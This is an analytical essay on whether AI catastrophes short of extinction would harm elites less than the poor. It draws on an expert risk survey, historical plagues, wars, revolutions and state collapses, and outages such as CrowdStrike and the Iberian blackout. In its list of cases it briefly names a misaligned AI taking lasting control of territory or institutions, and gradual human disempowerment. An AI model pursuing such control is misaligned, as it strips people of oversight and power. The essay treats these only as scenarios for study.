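# Whether AI catastrophes short of extinction would spare the wealthy and powerful

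## The dispute, and how to compare losses between groups

Researchers, politicians and campaigners disagree about who would suffer most if artificial intelligence (AI) caused a catastrophe. Some expect the damage to follow existing inequality, with poor people and poor countries suffering most while the rich escape. Others reply that a catastrophe would threaten everyone, including the people who built the system. Company owners and heads of government have a selfish reason to be careful if a catastrophe would harm them too. Otherwise, the pressure to be careful has to come from other people.

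### The two claims

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, give the most detailed version of the first claim. They expect AI that matches or beats people at economically valuable mental work to harm the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) "disproportionately", especially where states are weak, wars recur and growth depends on exports made with cheap labour. They expect automation to undercut that labour and autonomous weapons to make existing wars deadlier. Rulers would gain better surveillance where courts and civil society can do little to stop them. Manipulation would work better on populations that trust technology and have had less schooling, and models trained on Western data would further marginalise local cultures.

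The sixth route is mass death caused by a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Abungu and colleagues argue that deaths in the Global South would be especially unjust, because other countries built the technology and took most of the benefit. But they give no reason to think that such a system would kill more people in Nairobi than in San Francisco.

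Others have made the first claim more briefly. In July 2026 an independent United Nations panel warned that AI may worsen global inequalities, according to The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026). Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, wrote that the stakes are high for all but "particularly for the Global South". An article in Tech Policy Press said that job displacement by AI was already apparent in the Global South but still largely speculative in the United States and Europe.

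Critics in rich countries tend to start from the harm that AI does now. In 2023 AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) answered that existing systems do concentrated harm and are sure to worsen inequality, and that the greater danger has historically come from people who use a technology to gather wealth and power. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, September 2026) argued similarly that talk of existential risk gives executives a convenient way to avoid harms that everyone already knows about. Neither argument settles who would suffer in a catastrophe. Present harm to poor people is evidence about future disasters only if the same mechanisms, such as weak bargaining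 power, operate in both.

The executives whom Lennard criticises hold the second claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX had just joined calls for a slowdown, arguing that AI might become too powerful too soon and endanger humanity. Some of the industry's opponents use the same language. In Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026), the US senator Bernie Sanders warns of a technology that "threatens humanity" and calls on Congress to pause advanced AI development. The reasoning behind the claim is that a system outside human control would have no reason to spare the rich, and that once AI can do every job, programmers will be as redundant as miners. Still, a threat to all of humanity could harm some people sooner or more severely than others.

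The two camps overlap more than they appear to. Abungu and colleagues accept that extinction is possible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel that warned about inequality and is first author of a 2024 article that Abungu and colleagues cite on the prospect of mass death. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, treats catastrophic harm as a clear risk whether or not extinction follows. Poorer countries also see themselves as potential beneficiaries of AI, not only as future victims. According to The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026), they hope that AI will let them skip whole stages of technological development.

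### What counts as a catastrophe short of extinction

A catastrophe short of extinction is an event or process that kills, impoverishes or disempowers people on a very large scale but leaves human survivors. Writers on AI set very different minimums for that scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people, and humanity can still recover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

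Catastrophes short of extinction include some existential ones. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) adopts a common definition on which an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. A permanent dictatorship qualifies, and so does a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, though people could survive both. How elites would fare in such catastrophes is an open question, although a dictatorship would benefit at least the dictator.

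Eight cases bear on the dispute:

- Plague, war, revolution and state collapse, which have sometimes ruined past elites.
- Failures of digital systems, from outages of a few hours to much longer breakdowns.
- Job losses in rich countries, among office workers and manual workers.
- Job losses in poorer countries that sell outsourced services.
- A seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to take over a state.
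- Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces them.
- A partial takeover, in which a misaligned AI gains lasting control of some territory, institutions or resources but not of everything.
- Private refuges, where a few people try to sit out any of the above.

Real events may combine several items on the list. Bales uses "polycrisis" to mean a set of AI harms that make one another worse, including disinformation, wider access to weapons, lower wages and concentrated wealth. Someone well protected against each harm alone may not be protected against the combination. Whether extinction would affect everyone equally is a separate question.

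### Five groups

The categories "rich" and "poor" are too coarse to test either claim. The very wealthy live off assets, which a market crash can wipe out or a government can confiscate even if no one loses a job. Political and military officeholders draw their power from an institution and other people's loyalty, and some of them own little. Well-paid professionals, such as lawyers and programmers, are an elite only in a loose sense, since most of them depend on a salary.

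Outside the elite, a poor person in a rich country has few savings but may have a working state to fall back on. Many people in poorer countries have little savings and no working state. People in poorer countries also differ widely, and the millionaires and generals among them belong with the elite.

Comparisons between countries hide this last point. The AI surveillance that Abungu and colleagues fear would strengthen the officials who run it. Their examples include Uganda and Zimbabwe, where observers have warned about surveillance of politicians and business leaders as well as journalists and activists. The elite thus includes both the people who run the surveillance and some of its reported targets.

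### How the measure changes the answer

If a billionaire loses 90% of a $1 billion fortune and a labourer who earns $1,000 a year loses 30% of that income, the billionaire has lost three million times as much money ($900 million against $300) and three times as large a share. But the billionaire still has $100 million, enough to spend $1 million a year for a century. The labourer's income has dropped from about $2.74 a day to $1.92, and only the labourer goes hungry as a result.

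The billionaire and the labourer have both suffered an absolute loss, meaning they are worse off than before. A relative loss is a fall in what someone has compared with other people, and by that measure the labourer has gained. The billionaire's fortune used to equal a million years of the labourer's income and now equals about 143,000. Economists call a fall in inequality levelling, and it can happen while the poor starve. Conversely, if an AI boom doubled the fortune and raised the labourer's pay by 10%, the labourer would suffer a relative loss despite being better off than before.

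Well-being is often measured by the logarithm of a person's spending, so that every halving counts as an equal loss. If the billionaire's spending falls by 90%, in proportion to the fortune, this measure still ranks the billionaire's loss as greater, at ln(10), or about 2.3, compared with ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, for the labourer's 30% fall. A measure must give much more weight to losses near subsistence to rank the labourer's loss as greater. Most people would probably accept that weighting, but it is a moral choice, so two writers can agree on every fact about a disaster and still disagree about who lost most.

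### Four questions for every case

No single measure is enough, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each case. The first is who is exposed, meaning whose body, job or position the harm threatens. Wealth can raise exposure as well as lower it, since a person with no bank account loses nothing at first when the banks fail. The second is what reserves people have, such as savings, stored food, a second passport or relatives with land. Reserves determine how long a person can go without income before going hungry.

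Comparing losses between groups also means comparing how well they recover. Recovery depends on credit, skills, insurance and a government able to help, and it can take a generation. Two families with equal losses in the first month may be in very different circumstances ten years later.

The last question is whether the disaster destroys the institutions that make wealth useful. The billionaire's remaining $100 million is mostly a set of claims on other people. Shares need company law, deposits need a solvent bank, and a deed to a ranch needs courts and police to remove trespassers. A billionaire who loses 90% is still rich if those institutions survive, but if they collapse, $100 million may not buy a sack of rice, and the advantage shifts towards people with food, weapons, useful skills or loyal neighbours. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) describes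 private shelters and stockpiles that suggest some technology billionaires take this possibility seriously.

### What 272 experts said about vulnerability

Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of 272 specialists from 37 countries who is vulnerable. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the panel, 214 members completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel considered 24 risks over five years, and members rated only the risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

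The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. With "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, the averages fell to 12%, 12% and 11%. The authors caution that these numbers summarise the experts' beliefs, and that specialists who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues do. The catastrophic category also includes threats to humanity's existence, so the figures do not isolate catastrophes that leave survivors.

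The financial threshold is also biased, because it gives more weight to the losses of high earners. One panellist objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion total would count as catastrophic, even in a society that was otherwise flourishing. Labourers earning $1,000 a year would reach the same total only if 100 million of them lost a full year's income.

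The experts scored the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, defines vulnerability as a combination of exposure (how far an actor's people, operations and assets deal with or depend on AI) and sensitivity (how badly the actor would suffer if the hazard struck). AI users and "affected stakeholders", which include the general public, had median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. AI developers typically had medians of 3 to 4, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data had medians of 2 on most risks. The experts agreed most on the highest scores. They met the study's test of consensus (at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median) for 81% of the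 "extremely vulnerable" scores, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

This supports the first claim less than it seems to, because the categories are defined by roles in the AI industry, not by wealth. A billionaire with no stake in AI and a street vendor are both affected stakeholders. Many of the 24 risks, such as loss of privacy or exposure to toxic content, are everyday harms in which food reserves don't matter. The panel could also say little from experience about the Global South, since of the 211 members whose region the study lists, two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

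Infrastructure companies had low vulnerability scores on average, but not for environmental harm, security vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks, which can reach a data centre directly. The panel's written comments show a similar split. One expert called the Global South "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the North. Another, writing about inequality and jobs, rated the vulnerability of routine office workers and gig workers as very high and that of leading AI developers and cloud companies as low. But an expert on governance failures counted the developers among the vulnerable, because AI powerful enough to automate the whole economy, and earn them trillions, might also escape control and kill everyone.

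## How plague, war, revolution and state collapse have treated elites

Historians can use tax rolls, estate accounts and graves to measure who lost in past disasters, but there is no such evidence yet for an AI catastrophe. In several of those disasters, rich people lost much of their wealth and sometimes their lives. These cases are the best evidence for the claim that a large enough catastrophe spares nobody. How far they apply to AI depends on why the rich lost, because some of the reasons may disappear once machines can replace workers and soldiers.

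### Four causes of levelling

The historian Walter Scheidel (2017) traces every large fall in inequality on record to one or more of four causes: lethal pandemics, wars that mobilise a whole society, revolutions that remake society, and the collapse of states. He makes this argument in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, an extract from his book *The Great Leveler*.

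Plague, war, revolution and state collapse hurt the rich in different ways. A plague kills workers but leaves land and buildings standing, so labour becomes scarce, wages rise and land loses value. In a mass war, governments tax fortunes, control prices and let inflation erode savings, while bombing destroys property. Leaders who need millions of soldiers and factory workers also have reason to concede votes, union rights and welfare. Revolutionaries take what the rich own. When a state collapses, the rich lose the offices, connections and legal protection that their fortunes depend on.

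The list leaves out most of the violence in history. The Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War had mixed effects on inequality, peasant revolts usually failed, and economic crises reduced inequality only briefly. Civil wars in developing countries tend to make incomes more unequal. Abungu and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make existing wars in the Global South deadlier. If those wars follow the usual pattern, they will widen the gap between rich and poor in the countries where they occur.

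Scheidel told Stanford News, in *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, that it is "almost universally true" that redistribution has needed violence. His thesis is about what large-scale levelling requires, and it does not imply that violence reliably leads to redistribution. The effect of plague, for example, can vary widely.

### Who died in the Black Death

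The Black Death reached Europe in late 1347 and killed about half the people of Europe and the Mediterranean by 1352. English records are good enough to compare classes. Dewitte and Kowaleski, an anthropologist and a historian, collected these estimates for 1348 and 1349:

| Group in England | Share who died |
|---|---|
| Higher nobility | perhaps 4.5% in 1348 and 13% in 1349 |
| Bishops | under 18% |
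| Wealthy landowners | about 27% |
| Other clergy | about 45% |
| Rural tenants, mostly men | about 50% |
| Landless men | 56–57% |

A landless man was about twice as likely to die as a wealthy landowner. The comparison is rough because the figure for landless men comes from one abbey's estates, and the great landowners were a small group with an unusual mix of ages. Still, the order of the groups is hard to explain by chance.

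Nobody had a treatment, so wealth probably helped through better food and housing in the years before the plague arrived. Skeletons from a London plague cemetery support this, since people whose bones showed signs of earlier illness or hunger died in disproportionate numbers. The landowners' 27% death rate was still catastrophic, and a landowner with three grown brothers could expect to lose about one of them. The advantage of wealth shrank when plague returned in 1361, killing fewer people overall but nobles at a rate much closer to everyone else's.

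### Why wages rose, and why it took so long

Guido Alfani, in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*, uses a simple model of a farming economy to explain how mass death could benefit the workers who survived. Output (Y) depends on technology (A), land (R) and labour (L):

Y = A·Rᵅ·Lᵝ, where α and β add up to 1.

If workers earn what one more worker would add to output, the wage is w = βA(R/L)ᵅ. By the same reasoning the rent on an acre is r = αA(L/R)ᵝ. Dividing rent by wage gives:

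r/w = (α/β)·(L/R).

A plague that halves L and leaves R untouched therefore halves rents relative to wages. If α and β are both one half, wages rise by 41% and rents fall by 29%.

The ratio compares the rent from an acre with a worker's wage, though, not a landlord's income with a labourer's. Suppose half the landlords died too and the others inherited their land. Each surviving landlord would then collect 41% more rent, and the gap between landlords and labourers would be unchanged. If only 27% of landlords died, each survivor would collect about 3% less than before the deaths. The gap would narrow partly because more landlords survived to share the rent. The rules of inheritance can therefore matter as much as wages.

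In England, the pay of permanent farm workers stagnated for two decades after the plague and rose sharply only from the 1370s. *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, 2024) bases this finding on estate accounts from 1270 to 1440, valuing both the cash and the grain that lords paid. Employers had colluded through laws that capped wages and stopped workers from moving. Many workers also valued payment in grain as insurance, which made them slower to leave. Pay rose once grain became less attractive, other jobs improved and lords lost much of their power to compel people.

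Humphries and Weisdorf found in *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850* that one group of unskilled women workers missed the "golden age" that followed the plague. But the overall share of English households too poor to afford a modest basket of goods fell from 41% in 1290 to 22% in 1381. English landowners' income from land fell by 20 to 30% in the first half of the fifteenth century. Great lords kept their position despite the lower income, while many of the lesser gentry lost social standing.

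Elsewhere, rulers prevented the gain for much longer, or there was no gain. Epidemics after the Spanish conquest may have killed more than 80% of the people in parts of Mexico, yet real wages stayed flat through the sixteenth century, probably because the Spanish relied on forced labour. Spain already had too few people for its land before the Black Death. Losing more damaged trade and production, and income inequality rose for about four decades.

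### Wealth in Italy after the plague

Historians can use Italian tax records to track property as well as pay. They usually measure inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, if all households own the same amount, to 1, if one household owns everything. In the Tuscan city of Prato, the index for wealth fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356. In the nearby village of Santa Maria Impruneta, it fell from 0.556 in 1330 to 0.357 in 1350.

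Higher wages explain only part of this. Italian families divided property among their heirs, so a wave of deaths broke up large fortunes. Many people also inherited fields or houses they could not use and sold them cheaply to workers who had money to spend for the first time. The effect varied from place to place. In Toulouse the index fell from 0.752 to 0.606 over about six decades, whereas in Albi, also in southern France, it barely moved. In Prato inequality fell at first, but by 1402 the index stood at 0.743, higher than before the plague, although it later settled at a lower level. In Piedmont and several German cities inequality kept falling for about a century.

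In VoxEU's *The top rich in Europe in the long run of history*, Alfani tracked the share of wealth held by the richest tenth from 1300 to 2010. The series averages four Italian states (Piedmont, Florence, Naples and Venice) up to 1800 and then, as the American Economic Association explains, switches to France, the United Kingdom and Sweden. The share had only two large falls, after the Black Death and between 1915 and 1945. The richest tenth owned about 90% of wealth in 1910 and 64% in 2010. The 2010 figure is roughly the same as their share just before the Black Death. Most of the Italian records omit households with no property, so the early part of the series misses the poorest people.

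### Why later plagues did not level

Plague struck northern Italy again in 1629 and killed 30 to 35% of the population, about two million people. The deaths did not level wealth, although the resulting labour shortage should have had that effect too. Verona lost about 61% of its people and Padua 59%, yet wealth inequality there followed much the same course as in Cherasco, a town the plague missed entirely. In Ivrea, which has unusually detailed records, the Gini index dropped during the plague but had more than recovered by 1632.

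Alfani gives two main explanations. The first is that rich families had prepared. After the Black Death they adopted legal devices such as the *fideicommissum*, which passed a fixed set of family properties undivided from one generation to the next, even if many heirs died.

The other explanation is that employers needed fewer workers. Plague killed skilled craftsmen and the merchants who organised production, so workshops had less work for unskilled labourers. Some owners moved their money from industry into land, and competitors in northern Europe took over Italian markets. In Milan, real wages did not rise even though the city lost about 46% of its people. Alfani admits that parts of this account remain hypothetical, but it fits the wage data better than a model in which only the supply of labour changes.

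Poverty did fall in some places. In the Republic of Venice, where the plague killed about 40% of the population, the share of households with no property fell from 3.9% in 1600 to 2.3% in 1650. Wages had not risen and large fortunes had not broken up, so Alfani thinks poor families were more likely to have died than to have become richer. City authorities added to the deaths by expelling beggars and confining other poor people in places where the infection spread easily. Alfani, Di Tullio and Fochesato (2025), in *Wealth inequality and epidemics in the Republic of Venice (1400–1800)*, also found no large-scale levelling after the plague.

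Wealth did not protect all of Italy's elite from plague in the seventeenth century. Nearly 20% of the members of Venice's Great Council died in 1630, and plague killed 40% of the members of Genoa's two councils in 1656–57. Noble families were better protected than their individual members, because a family could expect to keep its property when a councillor died.

### War: Japan from 1938 to 1945

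Japan had one of the fastest wartime falls in top incomes. In *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886-2002*, Moriguchi and Saez (2006) used income tax statistics to estimate that the richest 1% received about 20% of the country's income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945.

Before the war, most of that income came from dividends, interest and rent. The wartime government wanted money and materials for weapons, so it capped dividends and controlled rents and prices. Inflation then destroyed the value of fixed payments. Moriguchi and Saez give the most weight to these controls and inflation. American bombing also destroyed factories and housing, and taxes rose steeply. Because their figures measure income before tax, taxes affected them mainly by making fortunes harder to rebuild.

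After Japan's defeat in the Second World War, the American-led occupation broke up the family-owned conglomerates, transferred farmland from landlords to tenants, taxed large fortunes heavily and strengthened unions. These reforms kept income concentration low through decades of rapid growth, and people at the top came to earn most of their income from employment instead of capital.

The position of wealth owners grew weaker well before Japan lost the war, while the officers and officials who ran the war economy gained power over them. The fall in inequality did not make anyone else better off at the time. Millions of Japanese people died in the war, and many city dwellers were hungry by 1945. A tenant farmer's family that eventually came to own its field might have lost a son in the Pacific.

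### Revolution: Russia, China and the grandchildren of landlords

After 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished private landownership in Russia without compensation and took over banks and industry. China's Communists gave landlords' fields to poorer peasants around 1950 and moved the peasants into collective farms within the decade. Scheidel counts such revolutions among the events that have reduced inequality most and also among the deadliest, comparable with the world wars. The French Revolution was far less bloody and reduced inequality far less.

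Landlords and factory owners lost nearly all their property, and many died. But far more peasants died, above all in the famines that followed collectivisation in both countries. Whether the old elite or the peasants were the main victims therefore depends on whether losses are measured in property or in lives.

Some of the old Chinese families have since recovered. In a 2021 paper, Alesina, Seror and colleagues compared the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite with other people in China. The revolutions had made the population much more equal in the short run, but decades later the grandchildren of the old elite earned about 16% more than others and had about 11% more years of schooling. Parents had passed on knowledge, skills and values, which officials could not confiscate, and networks of relatives had survived.

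This recovery is only partial, since an income 16% above other people's is a comfortable advantage but far less than owning the village. The comparison also cannot include landlords who died without grandchildren, and it provides little evidence about families that fled abroad. For those who stayed and survived, education and connections were the most durable part of their wealth.

### State collapse, and whether ordinary people gained

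In most past societies, the rich held political office or had close ties to those who did. When the western Roman empire broke up in the fifth century, leading families lost estates scattered across several provinces and access to the offices and taxes that had enriched them. Scheidel finds the same pattern as far back as the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom, about 4,000 years ago, and suggests that Somalia may be a modern example.

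Part of this levelling would occur even if farmers near subsistence were no better off. They would die if they lost most of their income, so when the highest incomes fall far enough, incomes among the survivors must move closer together.

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, writes in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) about large states that rest on domination, which he calls "Goliaths". As The Tyee (2025) describes his argument, the "dark ages" after a collapse were dark for kings, priests and warriors, while life for ordinary people was often better. One of his cases is the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE, when several states fell and the Greek script Linear B disappeared. Palace clerks had used the script mainly for inventories and accounts, so its loss may have mattered little to the farmers whose grain they recorded.

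Kemp also thinks that elites bring collapse on themselves. According to The Irish Times (2025), he believes that prosperity leads to competition for status and to private elites capturing the state, until citizens no longer trust one another enough to deal with a drought, disease or invasion. If he is right, extreme inequality is a threat to the rich, though they may benefit from it for centuries before a collapse. Kemp estimates that states last 326 years on average, and the largest ones 155, according to the Kirkus Reviews review of *Goliath's Curse*.

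The evidence about ordinary people is thin. Kemp himself accepts that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record, according to Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse* (2026). Historians can study bones and the remains of houses, but these are better evidence of how survivors lived than of how many people died during a collapse. Some evidence also counts against the view that collapse left ordinary people better off. In post-Roman Britain, good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins largely vanished, including from fairly humble homes.

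Kemp argues that Somalia was better off without its dictatorship, which fell in 1991. That may be true of many Somalis over the following decades, since the old regime was so brutal. But famine killed a very large number of people in 1992, while armed groups fought over food aid, and an average taken later leaves out those who died.

### Objections to Scheidel

Alfani agrees with Scheidel that catastrophes can reduce inequality, but objects that very few plagues did and that Scheidel does not really explain why the others did not. Plague leaves intact both property and the institutions that protect it, whereas wars and state collapse destroy one or the other, so the effect of a plague depends much more on law, taxes and the bargaining power of employers.

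Other critics doubt that levelling has to be violent. Alfani points to the welfare states and redistributive taxes that kept inequality low or reduced it further between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Iacono, reviewing the book, hoped it would lead researchers to look for peaceful routes to greater equality. Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, admired its scope but sought a more hopeful reading.

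Scheidel answers that the world wars made the post-war policies possible, even in countries that stayed out of the fighting. This is plausible, but it makes his thesis difficult to refute. Almost any peaceful fall in inequality since 1945 can count as an effect of the wars, and Scheidel concedes that peaceful falls are hard to separate from such effects. His best candidate for a peaceful exception is Latin America in the early 2000s, where inequality fell modestly.

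Alfani's objection matters more for the dispute about AI, which is over whether a catastrophe would be enough to bring elites down. The seventeenth-century plagues show that killing a third of the population may not be enough.

### If machines do the work and the fighting

Automation would leave intact several of the ways past catastrophes took wealth from the rich, but it would weaken most of the ways ordinary people benefited from them.

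A plague would raise wages less if machines did most of the work. If 100 people work alongside machines that do the work of 900 more, a disaster that kills half the people but leaves the machines running reduces the supply of labour from 1,000 to 950. In the farming model, with α still at one half, wages then rise by 2.6%, compared with 41% when people did all the work. Owners could cancel that gain by building machines to replace the 50 dead workers.

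This assumes that machines are close substitutes for people. Workers with a necessary skill that machines lack could still demand much higher pay, though employers might try to hold it down, as medieval lords did. A disaster that destroyed chip factories and power stations would also make human labour scarce again, if enough of the economy survived to employ people.

Most pandemics would be too small for the mechanism to matter. The influenza of 1918–19 killed 2.5 to 5 people in every thousand, and some research suggests that it raised income inequality. If someone used AI to design a disease that killed 2% of humanity, about 160 million people would die, but the model predicts that wages would rise by only about 1%, even without any machines.

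Mass war gave ordinary people influence because governments needed them to fight and to make weapons. A state with autonomous weapons and automated factories could refuse their demands. It would still need money, electricity and computer chips, and would have strong reasons to take them from their owners. Japan's undemocratic wartime government capped dividends because it wanted resources for the war. It also limited farm rents, partly to keep tenants growing food, a motive that automated farms would remove.

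Shareholders could therefore lose heavily in such a war without workers gaining anything. Whoever controlled the state would win, at least until a ruler began purging his own insiders. Japan's levelling lasted because the American occupiers wanted to break the power of landlords and conglomerates, which they associated with Japanese militarism, whereas the victor in an automated war might prefer to keep a defeated country's conglomerates intact.

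Revolution from below would become harder against a government with machines that reliably obeyed it, because they would not change sides. In February 1917 soldiers in Petrograd refused to go on shooting at crowds and joined them, which brought down the tsar within days. A government that commanded such machines could still confiscate fortunes, and data centres would be easy to seize because, like a landlord's fields, they are large and fixed in place.

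Dispossessed families might also find it harder to regain their status. The grandchildren of China's old elite benefited from skills and connections, but a family tradition of education would earn little if AI does skilled work better and more cheaply. Well-paid professionals would suffer most, since skill is the main thing they can pass on. Families would still benefit from having relatives in powerful offices.

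The threat to the rich from state collapse depends less on human labour than the threats from plague, war and revolution, and automation would not remove it. Shares in a fully automated company would still depend on working courts. Owners might use armed machines to defend a building or land, but they would still need a supply of electricity and spare parts.

A collapse today would not bring the benefits that Kemp sees in earlier ones. A Bronze Age farmer grew his own food and could keep the grain he had once handed to the palace. Most people now live in towns and buy their food, so they would run short long before a rich family with a full storeroom did.

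## When digital systems fail: the CrowdStrike outage, the Iberian blackout and longer breakdowns

Recent failures of digital systems show that the people who lose a service first are not necessarily those harmed most by its loss. Rich societies depend most on electricity, computers and food from shops. When the card network fails, a bank customer in Madrid can't pay for groceries, while a farmer in Malawi with a store of maize may not notice. This suggests that rich societies are more fragile than poor ones, and that a digital breakdown caused by AI would reverse the usual pattern in which poor people suffer most, but recent failures support only part of this argument.

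### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company whose Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a routine update for Windows machines, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that the most prominent of several errors was that one part of Falcon expected 21 inputs and another supplied only 20. When the update required the missing input, Falcon tried to read memory it was not allowed to access and crashed. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

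The update disabled over 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing whenever they restarted, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

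The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the insurance analysts Parametrix (2024), who put the direct loss to the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) at $5.4 billion, leaving out Microsoft. About a quarter of the companies had disruptions. Claims Journal (2024), Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) and IoT World Today's *CrowdStrike Outage Could Cost Fortune 500 Companies $5.4B* give Parametrix's figures by sector:

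| Sector of the Fortune 500 | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | $1,938 million |
| Banking | $1,149 million |
| Airlines | $860 million |
| Manufacturing | $36 million |

Manufacturing is the largest Fortune 500 sector by revenue, but it had less than 1% of the group's losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Every airline on the list had disruptions, at an average cost of $143 million. Insurance probably covered only 10 to 20% of the group's losses.

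These are losses to companies, and nobody has measured how they were divided between rich and poor households. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* describes passengers sleeping in airports and hospitals cancelling appointments. Researchers in California later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. CrowdStrike's shareholders saw the share price fall by about a third in the weeks after the outage, but it was back to its earlier level within about six months.

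There is no comparable estimate of losses by country. China and Russia largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. In India some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, but the central bank found only minor disruption, at ten banks and other lenders, partly because few Indian banks used the software. China's economy is among the most digital in the world, so the damage depended on which organisations used CrowdStrike rather than on how much technology a country used. CrowdStrike had only about 15% of the market for its kind of software, but its customers included airlines, banks and hospitals that many other people relied on.

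### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal had what a European expert panel called the most severe blackout on the continent in over 20 years, according to WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*. The blackout resulted from many interacting factors, not from a computer failure. They included weak voltage control and the sudden disconnection of generators in Spain, according to the panel's final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

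Power stations can help to hold voltage down, but they also disconnect automatically when it rises too high, to protect their equipment. The first ones disconnected at 12:32. Each disconnection left less equipment holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and cut off all electricity demand in both countries, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Operators needed 12 hours to restore supply in Portugal and 16 in Spain. France and Morocco sent electricity across their borders to help, so Spain depended partly on Morocco, a poorer country, for its recovery.

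Wealth made little difference to whether homes had power during the Iberian blackout. Rich and poor households in Madrid lost electricity at the same moment. Even most homes with solar panels went dark, because an ordinary solar installation shuts down when the grid fails. Trains stopped between stations, card payments failed, and phone masts stopped working as their batteries ran out. Hospitals, airports and data centres had diesel generators. The best-prepared households were often those with some cash and inexpensive equipment such as a gas stove and a battery radio.

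News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout. A family of three in Galicia died from the fumes of a generator they had apparently used to power a breathing machine, a woman near Valencia died after her oxygen equipment stopped, and a woman in Madrid died in a fire that a candle probably started. Most of the dead seem to have been ill or living with someone who was. The mild spring weather helped keep the number of deaths low. With so few, it is hard to tell whether income affected who died, and a longer failure in bad weather gives better evidence.

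### Who died in Texas in February 2021

In February 2021 a severe freeze disabled gas wells and power stations across Texas. To prevent the whole grid from collapsing, its operator ordered local utilities to cut supply. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for several days. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm. About two-thirds of these deaths were from cold, and roughly a tenth were from existing illnesses that the storm or the power cuts had made worse. Estimates based on excess deaths (those above the normal number for the time of year) put the total at around 700.

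Utilities tried not to cut the circuits that served hospitals and other essential services, so households and some nearly empty office towers on the same circuits kept their power too. The evidence that poor Texans were more likely to lose power is mixed. Satellite images of lights at night suggested that areas with many Black, Hispanic or other minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as mostly white areas, whatever their income. But researchers who looked only at the county around Houston found longer outages in low-income districts.

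The advantages of money were clearer once the power had gone out. A well-insulated house stays warm for longer, and a family with a car and a credit card can drive to a hotel. Ted Cruz, a US senator for Texas, flew to Cancún with his family, then returned when the trip became a scandal. People without such options burned charcoal indoors or ran car engines in garages. More than 1,400 people sought medical help for carbon monoxide poisoning. Black, Hispanic and Asian Texans were 72% of those poisoned, compared with 57% of the state's population, according to an investigation by ProPublica, the Texas Tribune and NBC News.

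Some owners of capital profited from the storm. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, earned about $2.4 billion from it by selling gas at record prices. Others lost heavily, and the state's largest electricity cooperative went bankrupt. A failure of this length shifted money from some owners to others, while the people who froze were mostly old, ill or badly housed.

### Failures in West Africa and Costa Rica

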